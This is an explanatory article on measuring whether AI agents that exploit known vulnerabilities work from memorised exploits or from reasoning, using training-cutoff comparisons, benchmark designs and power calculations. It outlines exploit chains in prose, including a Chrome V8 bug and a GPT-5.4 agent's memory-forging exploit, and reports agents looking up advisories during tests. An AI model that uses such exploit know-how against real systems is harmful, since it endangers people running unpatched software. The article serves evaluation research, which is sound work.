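# Separating exploit recall from exploit reasoning in tests of AI agents on known vulnerabilities

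## What is the difference between recalling an exploit and working one out?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its makers did not intend. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, with an identifier and a short description. People call both the entry and the flaw a CVE. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that uses the flaw to do something the attacker should not be able to do, such as run code on another person's computer. Since at least 2024, researchers have been giving published vulnerabilities to AI agents (language models that can run commands, read the results and try again) and counting how many the agents exploit.

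Exploit reasoning means that an agent succeeds by analysing the target program and working out an attack. Exploit recall means that its success depends on exploit code or steps for that particular vulnerability that the model saw in training. A success in a test on a known vulnerability could come from either, because language models learn from public text and code that includes exploits for well-known vulnerabilities.

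Anyone can download a published exploit, so a model that only recalls adds little beyond convenience. A model that reasons can attack a bug before anyone has published an exploit for it, while many systems are still exposed. Systems can stay exposed for a long time. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fix to the main Linux kernel often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and occasionally more than half a year. A vulnerability that has already been disclosed, normally with a patch, is usually called an N-day vulnerability, or a "one-day" when the disclosure is recent.

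### From discovery to write-up

CVE-2024-2887, a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, went through all the usual stages in six weeks. The security researcher Manfred Paul used it at the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and Google's notice dates the report to 21 March 2024. Google released a fixed Chrome on 26 March, and the CVE entry was published the same day, according to the timeline in *CVE-2024-2887*, a page by the security vendor SentinelOne. The entry's one-sentence description, as copied in *CVE-2024-2887* (2024) by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the type of flaw, the affected versions and the consequence, which is that a malicious web page can run code. It does not include the flaw's location in the source or how to trigger it.

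On 8 April a researcher posting as buptsb (2024) published what the post describes as the first public proof of concept. A proof of concept, or PoC, is input or code that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program. This one also let a script learn the memory address of an object inside the browser. That ability is an exploit primitive, a controlled capability built from a bug, such as reading or writing chosen memory, that an attacker uses to build a full exploit. Paul (2024) published the rest of the exploit on 2 May in *CVE-2024-2887*, explaining the root cause, how to use it to read and write memory inside the sandbox of V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), a second bug for escaping that sandbox, and how to then run code of the attacker's choice. The CVE record reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-2887 (GCVE-0-2024-2887)* now lists that article with the tag "exploit".

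What a model could remember about this bug depends on its training cutoff, the stated date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

| Training data ends | What the model could have seen about CVE-2024-2887 |
|---|---|
| Before 26 March 2024 | Next to nothing |
| 26 March to 7 April 2024 | The one-sentence entry and the corrected code |
| 8 April to 1 May 2024 | Also a PoC that yields one exploit primitive |
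| 2 May 2024 or later | Also a full account of a working exploit |

The version of GPT-4 that Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* had a cutoff of 6 November 2023, before anything about the bug was public. The GPT-5.1 Codex models in the study by Pu and colleagues have a cutoff of 30 September 2024, almost five months after Paul's write-up. A model may still be unable to recall a page that was in its training data, because much of that data leaves no retrievable trace.

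### What a test consists of

The same Chrome bug is one of 41 V8 vulnerabilities in *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark whose set-up has the parts that most such tests share. The target is a copy of V8 from just before the fix, in an isolated container. The prompt gives the agent the bug's identifier, a short description and the patch. The tools let it run shell commands, edit files, rebuild and debug the engine, and submit attempts for grading. Each model gets three runs per bug, each of up to 300 turns.

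Prompts differ a good deal between studies. Lee and Brumley give the agent the patch but no reference PoC, meaning a working PoC supplied as part of the task. By default, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, provide a reference PoC but not the patch. In a zero-day setting, the agent gets no information about the vulnerability and has to find it first. Despite the name, the vulnerability may have been public for years.

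*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these ingredients matter. Its agents had to build specific exploit primitives from known bugs in the Linux and Windows kernels. With the description and the patch, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks. It solved 23 when it was also given a reference PoC.

The success check needs equal attention, because studies count different results as "solved". Pu and colleagues asked for a PoC, and for most of their runs an automatic script accepted any kernel crash. Jang and colleagues do not accept a crash as success; on Windows, for instance, the agent must write a specific value to a specific address, both set by the checker. Wang and colleagues place a freshly generated secret where only unauthorised code can reach it, and a second AI agent then reviews whether the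 attack used the intended bug. A model might well remember enough to cause a crash but still have to work out the rest of the exploit.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k independent attempts. In 2024, Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 86.7% of 15 vulnerabilities at pass@5, although only 40.0% of its individual runs succeeded. The gap persists with newer models. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on their tasks with a reference PoC. On Linux, its average success rate per run was 40.8%, and it solved 21 of 25 tasks at least once. On Windows, it averaged 24.0% and solved 7 of 20.

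If every task had the same chance p of success on each attempt, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the Windows tasks, that formula gives about 75% at five attempts, but the actual figure was 35%, so the agent kept solving the same few tasks and failing the others. A comparison between two groups of vulnerabilities can therefore look different at pass@1 and pass@5. An exploit that a model half remembers, and gets right one time in five, has a fair chance of counting as a full success at pass@5.

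### Four sources of success

Suppose an agent exploits CVE-2024-2887. The model may have memorised exploit code for this bug and reproduced something close to Paul's attack. It may remember facts about the bug without any code, for example that V8 miscounted certain type definitions. It may have learned from other exploits how attackers turn a confusion between types into control over memory, and applied that here. Or the agent may have looked the answer up during the run, if the test allowed internet access.

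Reproducing remembered exploit code is the clearest case of recall. Looking up a solution online is neither recalling an exploit nor working one out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes lookup from training data contamination because an agent can find even a solution that is newer than the model.

Remembered facts are harder to classify. An agent that remembers which of V8's internal types to imitate, and how to get a new type numbered so that the engine treats it as that one, has remembered a step of the attack, which counts as recall. Remembering only what the description and the patch already contain gives the agent nothing new. Many facts fall between these two cases, and a tester who sees only the finished exploit cannot tell how many of them the agent remembered.

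Using general techniques counts as reasoning, though people disagree about this. Lee and Brumley report that their agents drew on "technique-level recall", meaning patterns for whole classes of bugs and standard ways of building primitives, and they compare this to what a human exploit researcher does. The comparison seems fair, within limits, because nobody expects human experts to reinvent their techniques for every bug, and it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter rule.

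But experts also judge whether a remembered technique suits the bug. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent working on a Linux kernel bug for kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits. The agent had to fill a freed piece of memory with an object it chose. It tried two kinds of object familiar from public exploits, but current kernels keep both in a different part of memory from the one it needed. The agent could not tell that a technique was unsuitable until it hit an error, whereas a trained expert can rule out such mismatches beforehand. Once the human researchers had explained the state of the memory allocator and named a suitable object, the agent took the right approach. This suggests that some apparent reasoning is recall of known techniques combined with trial and error.

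There is still a practical case for counting the use of general techniques as reasoning. An agent can apply them to a newly disclosed bug, even if clumsily, whereas a memorised exploit mostly doesn't carry over. Wang and colleagues made a similar distinction. They give no credit to a run that reproduces a known public exploit, but they do credit agents that use a published trick to get past a defence. The distinction is less clear when a new bug closely resembles an old one. Adapting a remembered exploit to the new bug is partly recall and partly reasoning, and no definition is likely to settle how much of each is involved.

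### Why one success rate cannot separate them

Of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested, only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, and only on one bug, CVE-2024-2887. Paul's write-up of that bug had been online for two years by then. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, succeeded on 18 of the 41 bugs, including this one. A model would get the same score whether it worked through the patch or remembered the article. Lee and Brumley changed memory addresses and test values between rounds, so an exploit with copied numbers fails, and their prompt tells the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability. Neither measure stops a model from using a method it remembers. They say they have not ruled out memorisation, though in the transcripts they describe, agents read the patch and build primitives from it.

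Reading transcripts only partly separates recall from reasoning. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at capture-the-flag puzzles, security exercises in which the player must recover a secret string called the flag. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the recovered flags had a demonstrated exploit behind them. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and judged that the model had derived 115 of them and recalled 9. Openly reciting the answer was therefore rare. However, an agent that remembers an exploit and then runs it also leaves a transcript with a real exploit in it, so the 62–87% may include remembered exploits.

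Models certainly recall some flags. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only each puzzle's description and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, an easy and much-discussed collection, complete and correct, but no model produced any from the harder NYU-CTF set. When the researchers renamed or reworded puzzles that the models had already solved, the models still solved most of them. Evidently, the same model can both recall answers and work them out. Flags are short fixed strings, though, and if a test generates a new secret for every run, a model can memorise only the method.

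Agents can also work out an exploit by reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 working on a V8 bug first reported in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The agent received a five-line PoC that crashed only a debug build of the engine, and turned it into an exploit that ran code, with several of the browser's normal defences switched off. A single case like this can't show what share of a success rate comes from reasoning, so researchers compare groups of runs to find out.

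A cutoff comparison compares success on vulnerabilities disclosed before the model's training cutoff with success on those disclosed after it, for which there should be little or nothing to recall. A public-exploit comparison compares success on vulnerabilities with and without a publicly available exploit. A description ablation repeats the task with the vulnerability description removed or made less informative.

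Stratification means sorting cases by a property they already have, such as their date or whether a public exploit exists. Ablation means changing what the agent receives while keeping the case the same. Pu and colleagues did both with 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. They sorted the vulnerabilities by patch date, 58 before the cutoff and 42 after, and in separate runs they withheld the kernel developers' message explaining the patch. Sorting by date also requires choosing which date to use. *SEC-bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, used the date the CVE number was reserved.

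Sorting also leaves open whether the two groups were equally hard. Pu and colleagues therefore checked the share of race conditions, which are bugs that depend on exact timing and were much harder for their agent. They were about as common before the cutoff (24.1%) as after it (23.8%). Ablation avoids this problem because each vulnerability serves as its own control. However, removing the description also makes the task harder for an agent that reasons, so a lower success rate does not by itself show recall.

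## Do agents do worse on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff?

So far, agents have done only slightly worse, if at all, on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff. Three studies of models from 2024 and 2025 statistically compared results from before and after the cutoff, and none found a significant drop. But all three asked agents to trigger or patch a bug, not to turn it into an exploit.

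### How the comparison works

A fair cutoff comparison uses the same agent, prompt, tools and limits on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff. The cutoff works as a natural experiment because the model's developer chose it for reasons unrelated to the vulnerabilities. A vulnerability disclosed in the month before the cutoff should be much like one disclosed in the month after, except that the model's training data may describe the earlier one.

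The success rate after the cutoff measures how well the agent does on bugs its model should never have read about. The gap between the success rates before and after the cutoff measures how much the chance to read about a bug adds. The gap could be zero even if the model remembers some exploits, because they may be ones it could have worked out anyway.

Better performance on vulnerabilities disclosed before the cutoff is harder to interpret. The model's training data may have included the CVE entry, the patch, a mailing list discussion and a working exploit, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The difference may also just reflect better knowledge of older versions of the software.

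Success rates vary by chance, so researchers usually apply Fisher's exact test. The test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven if the disclosure date made no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A high p-value means that chance could easily have produced the gap, not that the gap is zero.

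### What the comparison found in other fields

Researchers first made this comparison on programming puzzles, and later on vulnerabilities. In March 2023, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 on the competition site Codeforces, but 0 out of 10 recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this more systematically in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (later retitled *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*). They ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023.

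They also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public GitHub repositories and tested whether that count predicted success after controlling for the problem's difficulty. Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the count had no effect. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles with single answers, the same increase raised the odds of success by 47.8% before the cutoff, and neither model solved any of the seventy-odd later puzzles.

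Memorisation easily explains why GitHub popularity stopped mattering for the later problems, while greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain it. Roberts and colleagues still could not rule out a hidden factor that affected both a problem's exposure and the models' success on it.

Newer models still do worse on some tasks when the material postdates their training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) had models give probabilities for questions with known resolution dates. Every model with enough questions resolved before its cutoff was more accurate on those than on later ones, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet. On the 94 questions the study treats as clean, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth.

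So the design can detect memorisation when there is a lot of it. But recall probably helps less with exploits than with questions about events, because the answer to such a question is a single fact, while a PoC for a kernel bug has to compile, run and reach a particular state in a particular build. We should therefore expect roughly the small gap found in the security studies, even from models that have memorised a lot.

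### Which date counts

The details of a bug sometimes come out in stages, as they did for the Chrome bug CVE-2024-2887. The tester's choice of which event counts as disclosure can then determine whether the bug falls before or after the training cutoff. The three security studies chose different events.

*SEC-bench* sorted vulnerabilities by the date their CVE numbers were reserved. Organisations often reserve a number well before they publish anything under it. For example, a flaw in the Python package Astropy, one of the 15 vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues used in 2024, has a number from 2023 (CVE-2023-41334), but its entry dates from 18 March 2024. Sorting by reservation date could place it before a training cutoff in late 2023, although nothing had yet been published for a model to recall. It could also place a bug after the cutoff when details were already public. Many of the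 bugs in *SEC-bench* have reports on public trackers such as GitHub Issues, where a reporter can post a crashing file before asking for a CVE number.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark from some of the researchers who later built ExploitGym, used the disclosure date to sort vulnerabilities into those from before and after a model's training cutoff. This date is a better guide to what the model could have seen in training, since most people learn about a vulnerability when it is disclosed. But in open-source projects, the fix is often in the public code before anyone announces the flaw. The training data may therefore include the patch for a vulnerability disclosed after the cutoff, along with the developer's message about what was wrong.

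Pu and colleagues used the date a developer submitted the patch. That is usually the earliest of the public events, so their "after" group should be the least likely of the three to include bugs that were public before the cutoff. Their "before" group, however, may include bugs patched shortly before the cutoff that had no public exploit until after it, because Google's kernelCTF programme, the source of their bugs, releases exploits and write-ups only after a grace period.

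| Date used | Study | Wrongly "before" | Wrongly "after" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number reserved | *SEC-bench* | Number reserved early, details published after the cutoff | Public bug report existed before the reservation |
| Vulnerability disclosed | Wang and colleagues, CyberGym | Disclosed before the cutoff, usable PoC or exploit published later | Patch already in the public code |
| Patch submitted | Pu and colleagues | Patched before the cutoff, exploit published later | Bug discussed in public before the patch |

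Both kinds of mistake make the two groups more alike. A poor dating rule will therefore tend to hide recall rather than invent it.

The cutoff date itself is also inexact. *SEC-bench* puts GPT-4o's cutoff in September 2023, while Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing*, put it in October. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tested models on facts that had recently changed, found that some models' scores began to fall before the stated cutoff, probably because little had yet been written online about the last few months. Roberts and colleagues also point out that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Training data may therefore lack some vulnerabilities disclosed shortly before the cutoff and include some disclosed after it, which would again narrow a real gap in performance.

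Jang and colleagues set rules for CVEs published around a model's training cutoff. If the developer gives an exact day, a CVE published on that day counts as "before". If the developer gives only a month, the researchers exclude every CVE from that month. They could not classify any CVEs for Kimi K2.5 because its developer has not documented a cutoff.

Another option is to split the bugs by the model's release date instead of its training cutoff. Anything newer than the release is also newer than the original training data, though the "before" group then contains some bugs the model never saw. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) did this for bug fixing in the LLVM compiler. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues fixed after their release than on the full set. However, experts later rejected every fix by one of the two agents that had passed the success check, which makes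 the comparison less reliable.

None of these dates helps if the agent can search the web. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in mobile apps, therefore treats any public disclosure as information the agent could have used, even if it came after the training cutoff. An audit of 124 runs that had triggered a flaw found 4 in which the agent looked up an advisory. All 4 involved the same app, whose vulnerability had been public since 2023.

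### Results before and after the cutoff

The table gives the number of successes and the number of cases on each side. The counts for *SEC-bench* follow from its percentages.

| Study | Model | Task | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Exploit (pass@5) | 4/4 | 9/11 (82%) |
| *SEC-bench* | GPT-4o | PoC | 1/15 (6.7%) | 0/15 |
| | GPT-4o | Patch | 5/15 (33.3%) | 6/15 (40.0%) |
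| | Claude 3 Haiku | PoC | 0/15 | 0/15 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | Patch | 3/15 (20.0%) | 2/15 (13.3%) |
| Wang and colleagues, CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | PoC | 169/1,419 (11.9%) | 11/88 (12.5%) |
| | GPT-4.1 | PoC | 133/1,365 (9.7%) | 8/142 (5.6%) |
| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | PoC | 108/1,394 (7.7%) | 9/113 (8.0%) |
| | o4-mini | PoC | 33/1,365 (2.4%) | 4/142 (2.8%) |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high reasoning | PoC | 34/58 (58.6%) | 22/42 (52.4%) |
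| | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning | PoC | 28/58 (48.3%) | 19/42 (45.2%) |

The GPT-4 result from 2024 is the only one in the table that concerns full exploits. The agent failed on two of the 15 vulnerabilities, both newer than the cutoff. Its success rate was therefore 100% on the four older vulnerabilities and 82% on the 11 newer ones, but the difference means very little with only four older cases. Fang and colleagues also gave other explanations for the failures. One target was a web application that the agent could not navigate because its menus ran on JavaScript. The other vulnerability had a detailed description in Chinese, while the prompt was in English.

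If the stated cutoff is right, GPT-4 could not have learned the exploits for the nine later vulnerabilities in training, but it could have found them online because the agent had a web search tool. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about recall but hardly any about reasoning. Later studies prevented such lookups. Pu and colleagues blocked internet access during PoC generation, and their agent still succeeded on about half of the newer bugs.

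The comparison in *SEC-bench* has a different weakness, which is that it tested weak models. *SEC-bench* used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku because their early cutoffs left more later vulnerabilities to draw on, and it randomly selected 15 cases from each side of the cutoff. Across both models and both groups, only one of 60 PoC attempts succeeded. More patching attempts succeeded, but GPT-4o patched one more of the newer cases than of the older ones, while Haiku patched one fewer. A paired test of the before and after results gave a p-value of 0.27. These results are too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

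CyberGym is much larger. Its agents receive a description and the source code and have to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Most of its 1,507 vulnerabilities came from an existing collection that stopped in July 2024, so Wang and colleagues added 139 newer ones, which also let them compare results before and after a model's training cutoff. They did this for the four models that had more than 50 vulnerabilities after the cutoff. Three did very slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities, while GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two fifths. That drop is the only result in the table that fits recall, but its p-value is 0.13, so it could be chance. The comparison for o4-mini has the same number of cases on each side of the cutoff and shows no drop, though four successes are too few to tell whether the later vulnerabilities were harder.

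CyberGym is also limited evidence here because a cutoff comparison can find recall only if the older group contains exploits that a model could have memorised. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs. The PoC for each bug is a file, which is longer than 100 bytes for about two thirds of the benchmark, and a language model is unlikely to have memorised many of those files. Wang and colleagues also argue that the reasoning needed to reproduce these bugs is not publicly available for training. If that is right, the small gap shows that there was little to memorise, and we can't infer from it what models do with exploits that people have published and explained.

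Pu and colleagues used 100 Linux kernel bugs that are better suited to this question. Researchers had exploited all of them for kernelCTF, and exploit code and a technical write-up are online for many, so if memory helps agents anywhere, it should help here. The agent received the patch, including the developer's message, and had up to ten hours to build a PoC. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did 6.2 percentage points worse on the newer bugs (p = 0.55), and GPT-5.1 Codex did 3.1 points worse (p = 0.84). When Pu and colleagues reran the stronger model on all 100 bugs with the same setup, its success rate moved from 56% to 52%, so differences of this size can occur by chance.

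Recall might also show up in the logs, because an agent that remembers a PoC should get it right on the first try, whereas one that works it out will usually need several attempts. The stronger model succeeded with the first PoC it compiled in 6 runs, 3 of them on bugs patched after the cutoff. The weaker model did so in 10 runs, 3 of them on bugs patched after the cutoff. These first-try successes made up 9% of the stronger model's successes on bugs patched before the cutoff and 14% on bugs patched after it. For the weaker model, the shares were 25% and 16%. First-try successes were therefore not consistently more common on older bugs, although the numbers are very small.

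However, these agents only had to cause a crash, and a published exploit would save the most work in the steps after that. An agent might trigger old and new bugs equally well and still depend on what it memorized in training to exploit the old ones.

### What a single later success proves

Some researchers have tested a model on one recent vulnerability instead of comparing groups of them. An agent that could only replay exploits from its training data would never succeed on a bug disclosed after its cutoff, so one genuine success is enough to show that recall is not necessary.

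In *ExploitGym*, Wang and colleagues describe an agent using GPT-5.4 to exploit a V8 bug from October 2025, after the model's stated cutoff of 31 August 2025. The agent worked out that the bug depended on the kind of object on which the script called a string function, not on the particular value in the PoC it received. It then built a different object that made the engine read past the end of a piece of memory. Next, it forged a string that let it read memory anywhere in the process, and finally it got the program to run a command. The model cannot have copied this sequence from an exploit for the same bug if no such exploit existed when its training data ended.

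The agent's techniques, such as forging objects and redirecting a function call, depended on the test conditions. When Wang and colleagues switched the browser's usual defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

The test by Feng and colleagues is less clear-cut. They built RANDLUZZ, a system in which a language model helps a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of partly random inputs to a target until something breaks. The model prepares starting inputs that reach the faulty function and writes code that alters them to suit the bug. They worried that the model might be relying on memorized information, so they tried the system with GPT-4o on CVE-2024-34459, a memory error in the tool xmllint. Information about the flaw became public in May 2024, several months after the model's training cutoff. The system triggered it in 941 seconds.

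That rules out a remembered PoC about as well as the V8 case does. But the fuzzer did part of the work, and Feng and colleagues do not report how long an ordinary fuzzer takes on the same bug, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from GPT-4o's reasoning. The result is also a crash, not an exploit.

Neither case gives a success rate. Researchers pick case studies because they are instructive, and usually because the attempt succeeded. A model that exploits one new vulnerability in fifty could produce the same kind of case study as a model that exploits half of them. One success on a newer vulnerability also doesn't show how the model exploited the older ones, since an agent that can reason may still rely on memory when it can.

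In CyberGym's zero-day setting, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after its cutoff, or 3.5%, the same share as for the benchmark as a whole. The agent had no description to follow and, if the dates are right, no published account to remember. Five successes out of a known total are more persuasive than a single case, though they fall short of a full comparison, and the agent failed on the other 96%.

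### The shortage of recent vulnerabilities

Models released in 2026 are much better at these tasks, and comparing their performance on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after their training cutoffs would be more useful than anything in the table above. This is hard because few vulnerabilities have been disclosed since the newest models' cutoffs.

Jang and colleagues compared the publication dates of all 40 CVEs in their kernel benchmark with the documented training cutoffs of their models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had one CVE published after their cutoff, and no model had more than three. Counting every combination of agent, model and task gives 16 post-cutoff results, but these cover only three vulnerabilities. Thirteen of the 16 were on Windows tasks, which the agents found harder than the Linux ones, so a pooled success rate would probably have shown a drop unrelated to memory.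 The researchers published the counts but chose not to calculate a rate, which seems the right decision.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a larger benchmark that asks agents to write programs that scan source code for known types of flaw, also has too few recent vulnerabilities to answer this question. Of its 300 vulnerabilities, three were published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, one after the release of GLM-5.2, and none after the release of any other model tested. Even those may have had public code or patches earlier. *CheckerBench* instead changed the wording and identifiers in its tasks to test whether unfamiliar names made the models perform worse.

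Pu and colleagues could make their comparison because their models' training cutoff, the end of September 2024, was unusually old for the time. Their data runs to November 2025, almost 14 months later, and includes 42 usable bugs from that period, or about three a month. At that pace, a tester who wanted as many for GPT-5.4 would have had to wait until roughly the end of October 2026. Companies can avoid some of the delay by testing their own models on very recent targets, but an outside group that relies on published exploits will usually be testing a model that already has a successor.

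## How much memorisation could the cutoff comparisons miss?

The cutoff comparisons could miss a lot of memorisation. Pu and colleagues ran the most relevant one, on kernel bugs that researchers had already exploited. A study the size of theirs would miss a true 20-percentage-point drop in success rate about half the time. Wrong cutoff dates and differences in difficulty between older and newer bugs can hide more memorisation.

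A gap that is not statistically significant can still be real, but Pu and colleagues concluded from such a gap that success does not depend on the cutoff. They relied on this conclusion when they compared their agent with SyzDirect, a Linux kernel fuzzer that doesn't work on newer kernel versions. The agent reproduced 57 of the 85 older bugs in SyzDirect's own test set. The cutoff comparison was too small to rule out that the model remembered some of those bugs, in which case part of its lead over the fuzzer came from memory.

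### How large a gap could go unnoticed

The standard error of a gap is roughly how far the measured gap would typically stray from the true one if someone repeated the study with a fresh sample of bugs. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ older and n₂ newer bugs, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the stronger model in the kernel study, reproduced 34 of 58 older bugs and 22 of 42 newer ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.00418 + 0.00594), or about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, from −13 to +26 points. The model's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 13 points higher on newer bugs to 26 points lower. If it were 26 points lower, something the newer bugs lacked would account for over two fifths of the model's success on the older ones.

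Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which here requires a true gap of about 28 points, or 2.8 standard errors. If the true gap were 10 points, only about one such study in six would get a significant result.

The table applies the same formula to the counts from all three studies. Positive gaps mean worse results after the cutoff. The last column divides the upper end of the interval by the success rate before the cutoff, to show how much of the earlier success might have depended on the bugs' age. The figures are rough where there were few successes.

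| Study | Model and task | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Top of interval as share of earlier success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, PoC | +6 | −13 to +26 | 44% |
| | GPT-5.1 Codex, PoC | +3 | −17 to +23 | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues, CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PoC | −1 | −8 to +7 | 55% |
| | GPT-4.1, PoC | +4 | 0 to +8 | 84% |
| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning, PoC | 0 | −5 to +5 | 64% |
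| | o4-mini, PoC | 0 | −3 to +2 | 100% |
| *SEC-bench* | GPT-4o, patch | −7 | −41 to +28 | 83% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku, patch | +7 | −20 to +33 | 100% |

CyberGym's intervals are narrow, but its models solved so few tasks that a gap of a few points would be most of their success rate. The interval for GPT-4.1 only just includes zero, although the p-value was 0.13, because the simple formula overstates precision when one group has just eight successes. Newcombe's method is more reliable for small counts and gives −1 to +7 points. The upper end is still about three quarters of GPT-4.1's success rate on older bugs.

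The shortage of newer bugs causes most of this uncertainty. GPT-4.1 was tested on 1,365 older bugs and 142 newer ones, and its standard error was 2.1 points. Even an unlimited supply of older bugs would reduce that only to 1.9.

*SEC-bench* compares 15 cases from each side of the cutoff, so one case changes the success rate on its side by 6.7 percentage points. If an agent failed on every newer case, it would have to succeed on at least five of the older ones for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result. GPT-4o produced one working PoC in total, so that part of the study had almost no chance of detecting recall.

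A study needs roughly 390 bugs on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap in success rates when about half of all attempts succeed. kernelCTF yields about three usable bugs a month, so collecting 390 from after the cutoff would take more than ten years.

Running the same bugs again would narrow the interval only modestly. In a second run on all 100 bugs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost 11 of its earlier successes and gained 7 new ones. Those 18 changes suggest that a little over a third of the variation in results is chance within a run, and the rest comes from differences between bugs. Even with unlimited repeats, the interval would extend about 16 points to either side.

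Showing that the cutoff makes no important difference requires another kind of test, in which researchers choose a margin in advance, say 10 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. Neither kernel result comes close to passing. All four CyberGym results would pass, but a 10-point margin means little for models that solve only 2% to 12% of the tasks.

### More models do not mean more bugs

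Testing several models on the same bugs produces more results, but those results aren't independent. If a bug is unusually hard, most of the models will fail on it.

Jang and colleagues declined to calculate a success rate from their 16 post-cutoff results. A pooled rate would mostly reflect one Windows bug and two weak models. Their kernel benchmark includes ten combinations of agent and model with a documented cutoff. The Windows bug is the newest CVE and came out after all of their cutoffs, so it accounts for ten of the 16 results. The other six come from three combinations tested on two slightly older CVEs. Two of those combinations run Claude Haiku 4.5 and one runs Gemma 4 31B. Even with a reference PoC, none of the three solved more than 2 of the benchmark's 45 tasks.

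In their repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on the Windows tasks, the average success rate was 24%. Treating the five runs as the sample gives a 95% interval of 17% to 31%, while resampling the 20 tasks gives 9% to 41%. The wider interval is the relevant one for cutoff comparisons, which are always about how the agent would do on other bugs.

The same caution applies to the two larger studies. The two models Pu and colleagues tested have the same cutoff and attempted the same 100 bugs, so their two small gaps do not independently confirm each other. In CyberGym, all four models were tested on the same 1,507 bugs.

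### When the cutoff date is wrong

Suppose that seeing a published exploit in training raises a model's success rate on that bug by r points. Let f be the share of "before" bugs whose exploits the model saw, and g the share of "after" bugs whose exploits it saw. If the bugs are otherwise alike, the expected gap is

gap = r × (f − g)

If the split were perfect, f would be 100%, g would be 0%, and the gap would equal r. If f is 60% and g is 10%, a benefit (r) of 20 points produces a gap of 10 points, which the kernel study would usually miss.

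Late write-ups and sparse training data from the last months before the cutoff both lower f. If the developer continues training the model on newer material, g rises.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured how model knowledge fades, using financial facts instead of vulnerabilities. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, had models answer them without tools, and looked for the month in which accuracy settled at a lower level. For Claude Haiku 5.5 that month was June 2026, the same as Anthropic's stated cutoff. But its accuracy had begun to fall in October 2025, so its knowledge was already incomplete for about eight months before the cutoff.

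GPT-5.6-Sol has a stated cutoff of 16 February 2026, but its accuracy did not fall to the lower level until June. When Li and colleagues repeated the estimate on resampled questions, most of the dates fell between March and June. A tester who trusts the stated cutoff might therefore count a bug disclosed in April 2026 as new to the model even if the model was trained on text about it. Central-bank decisions and share prices get far more coverage than kernel exploits, so the dates for security knowledge could differ.

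Developers do not always mean the same thing by "cutoff". Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and the "training data cutoff" is the date up to which any training data was used. For Haiku 4.5, these are February 2025 and July 2025.

The difference affects Jang and colleagues' few post-cutoff results. They used February 2025 as the cutoff for Haiku 4.5, which put three CVEs after it. Only one CVE came after the May 2025 cutoff they used for Claude Opus 4.6, so the other two must date from March to May, a period that Haiku's training data covers.

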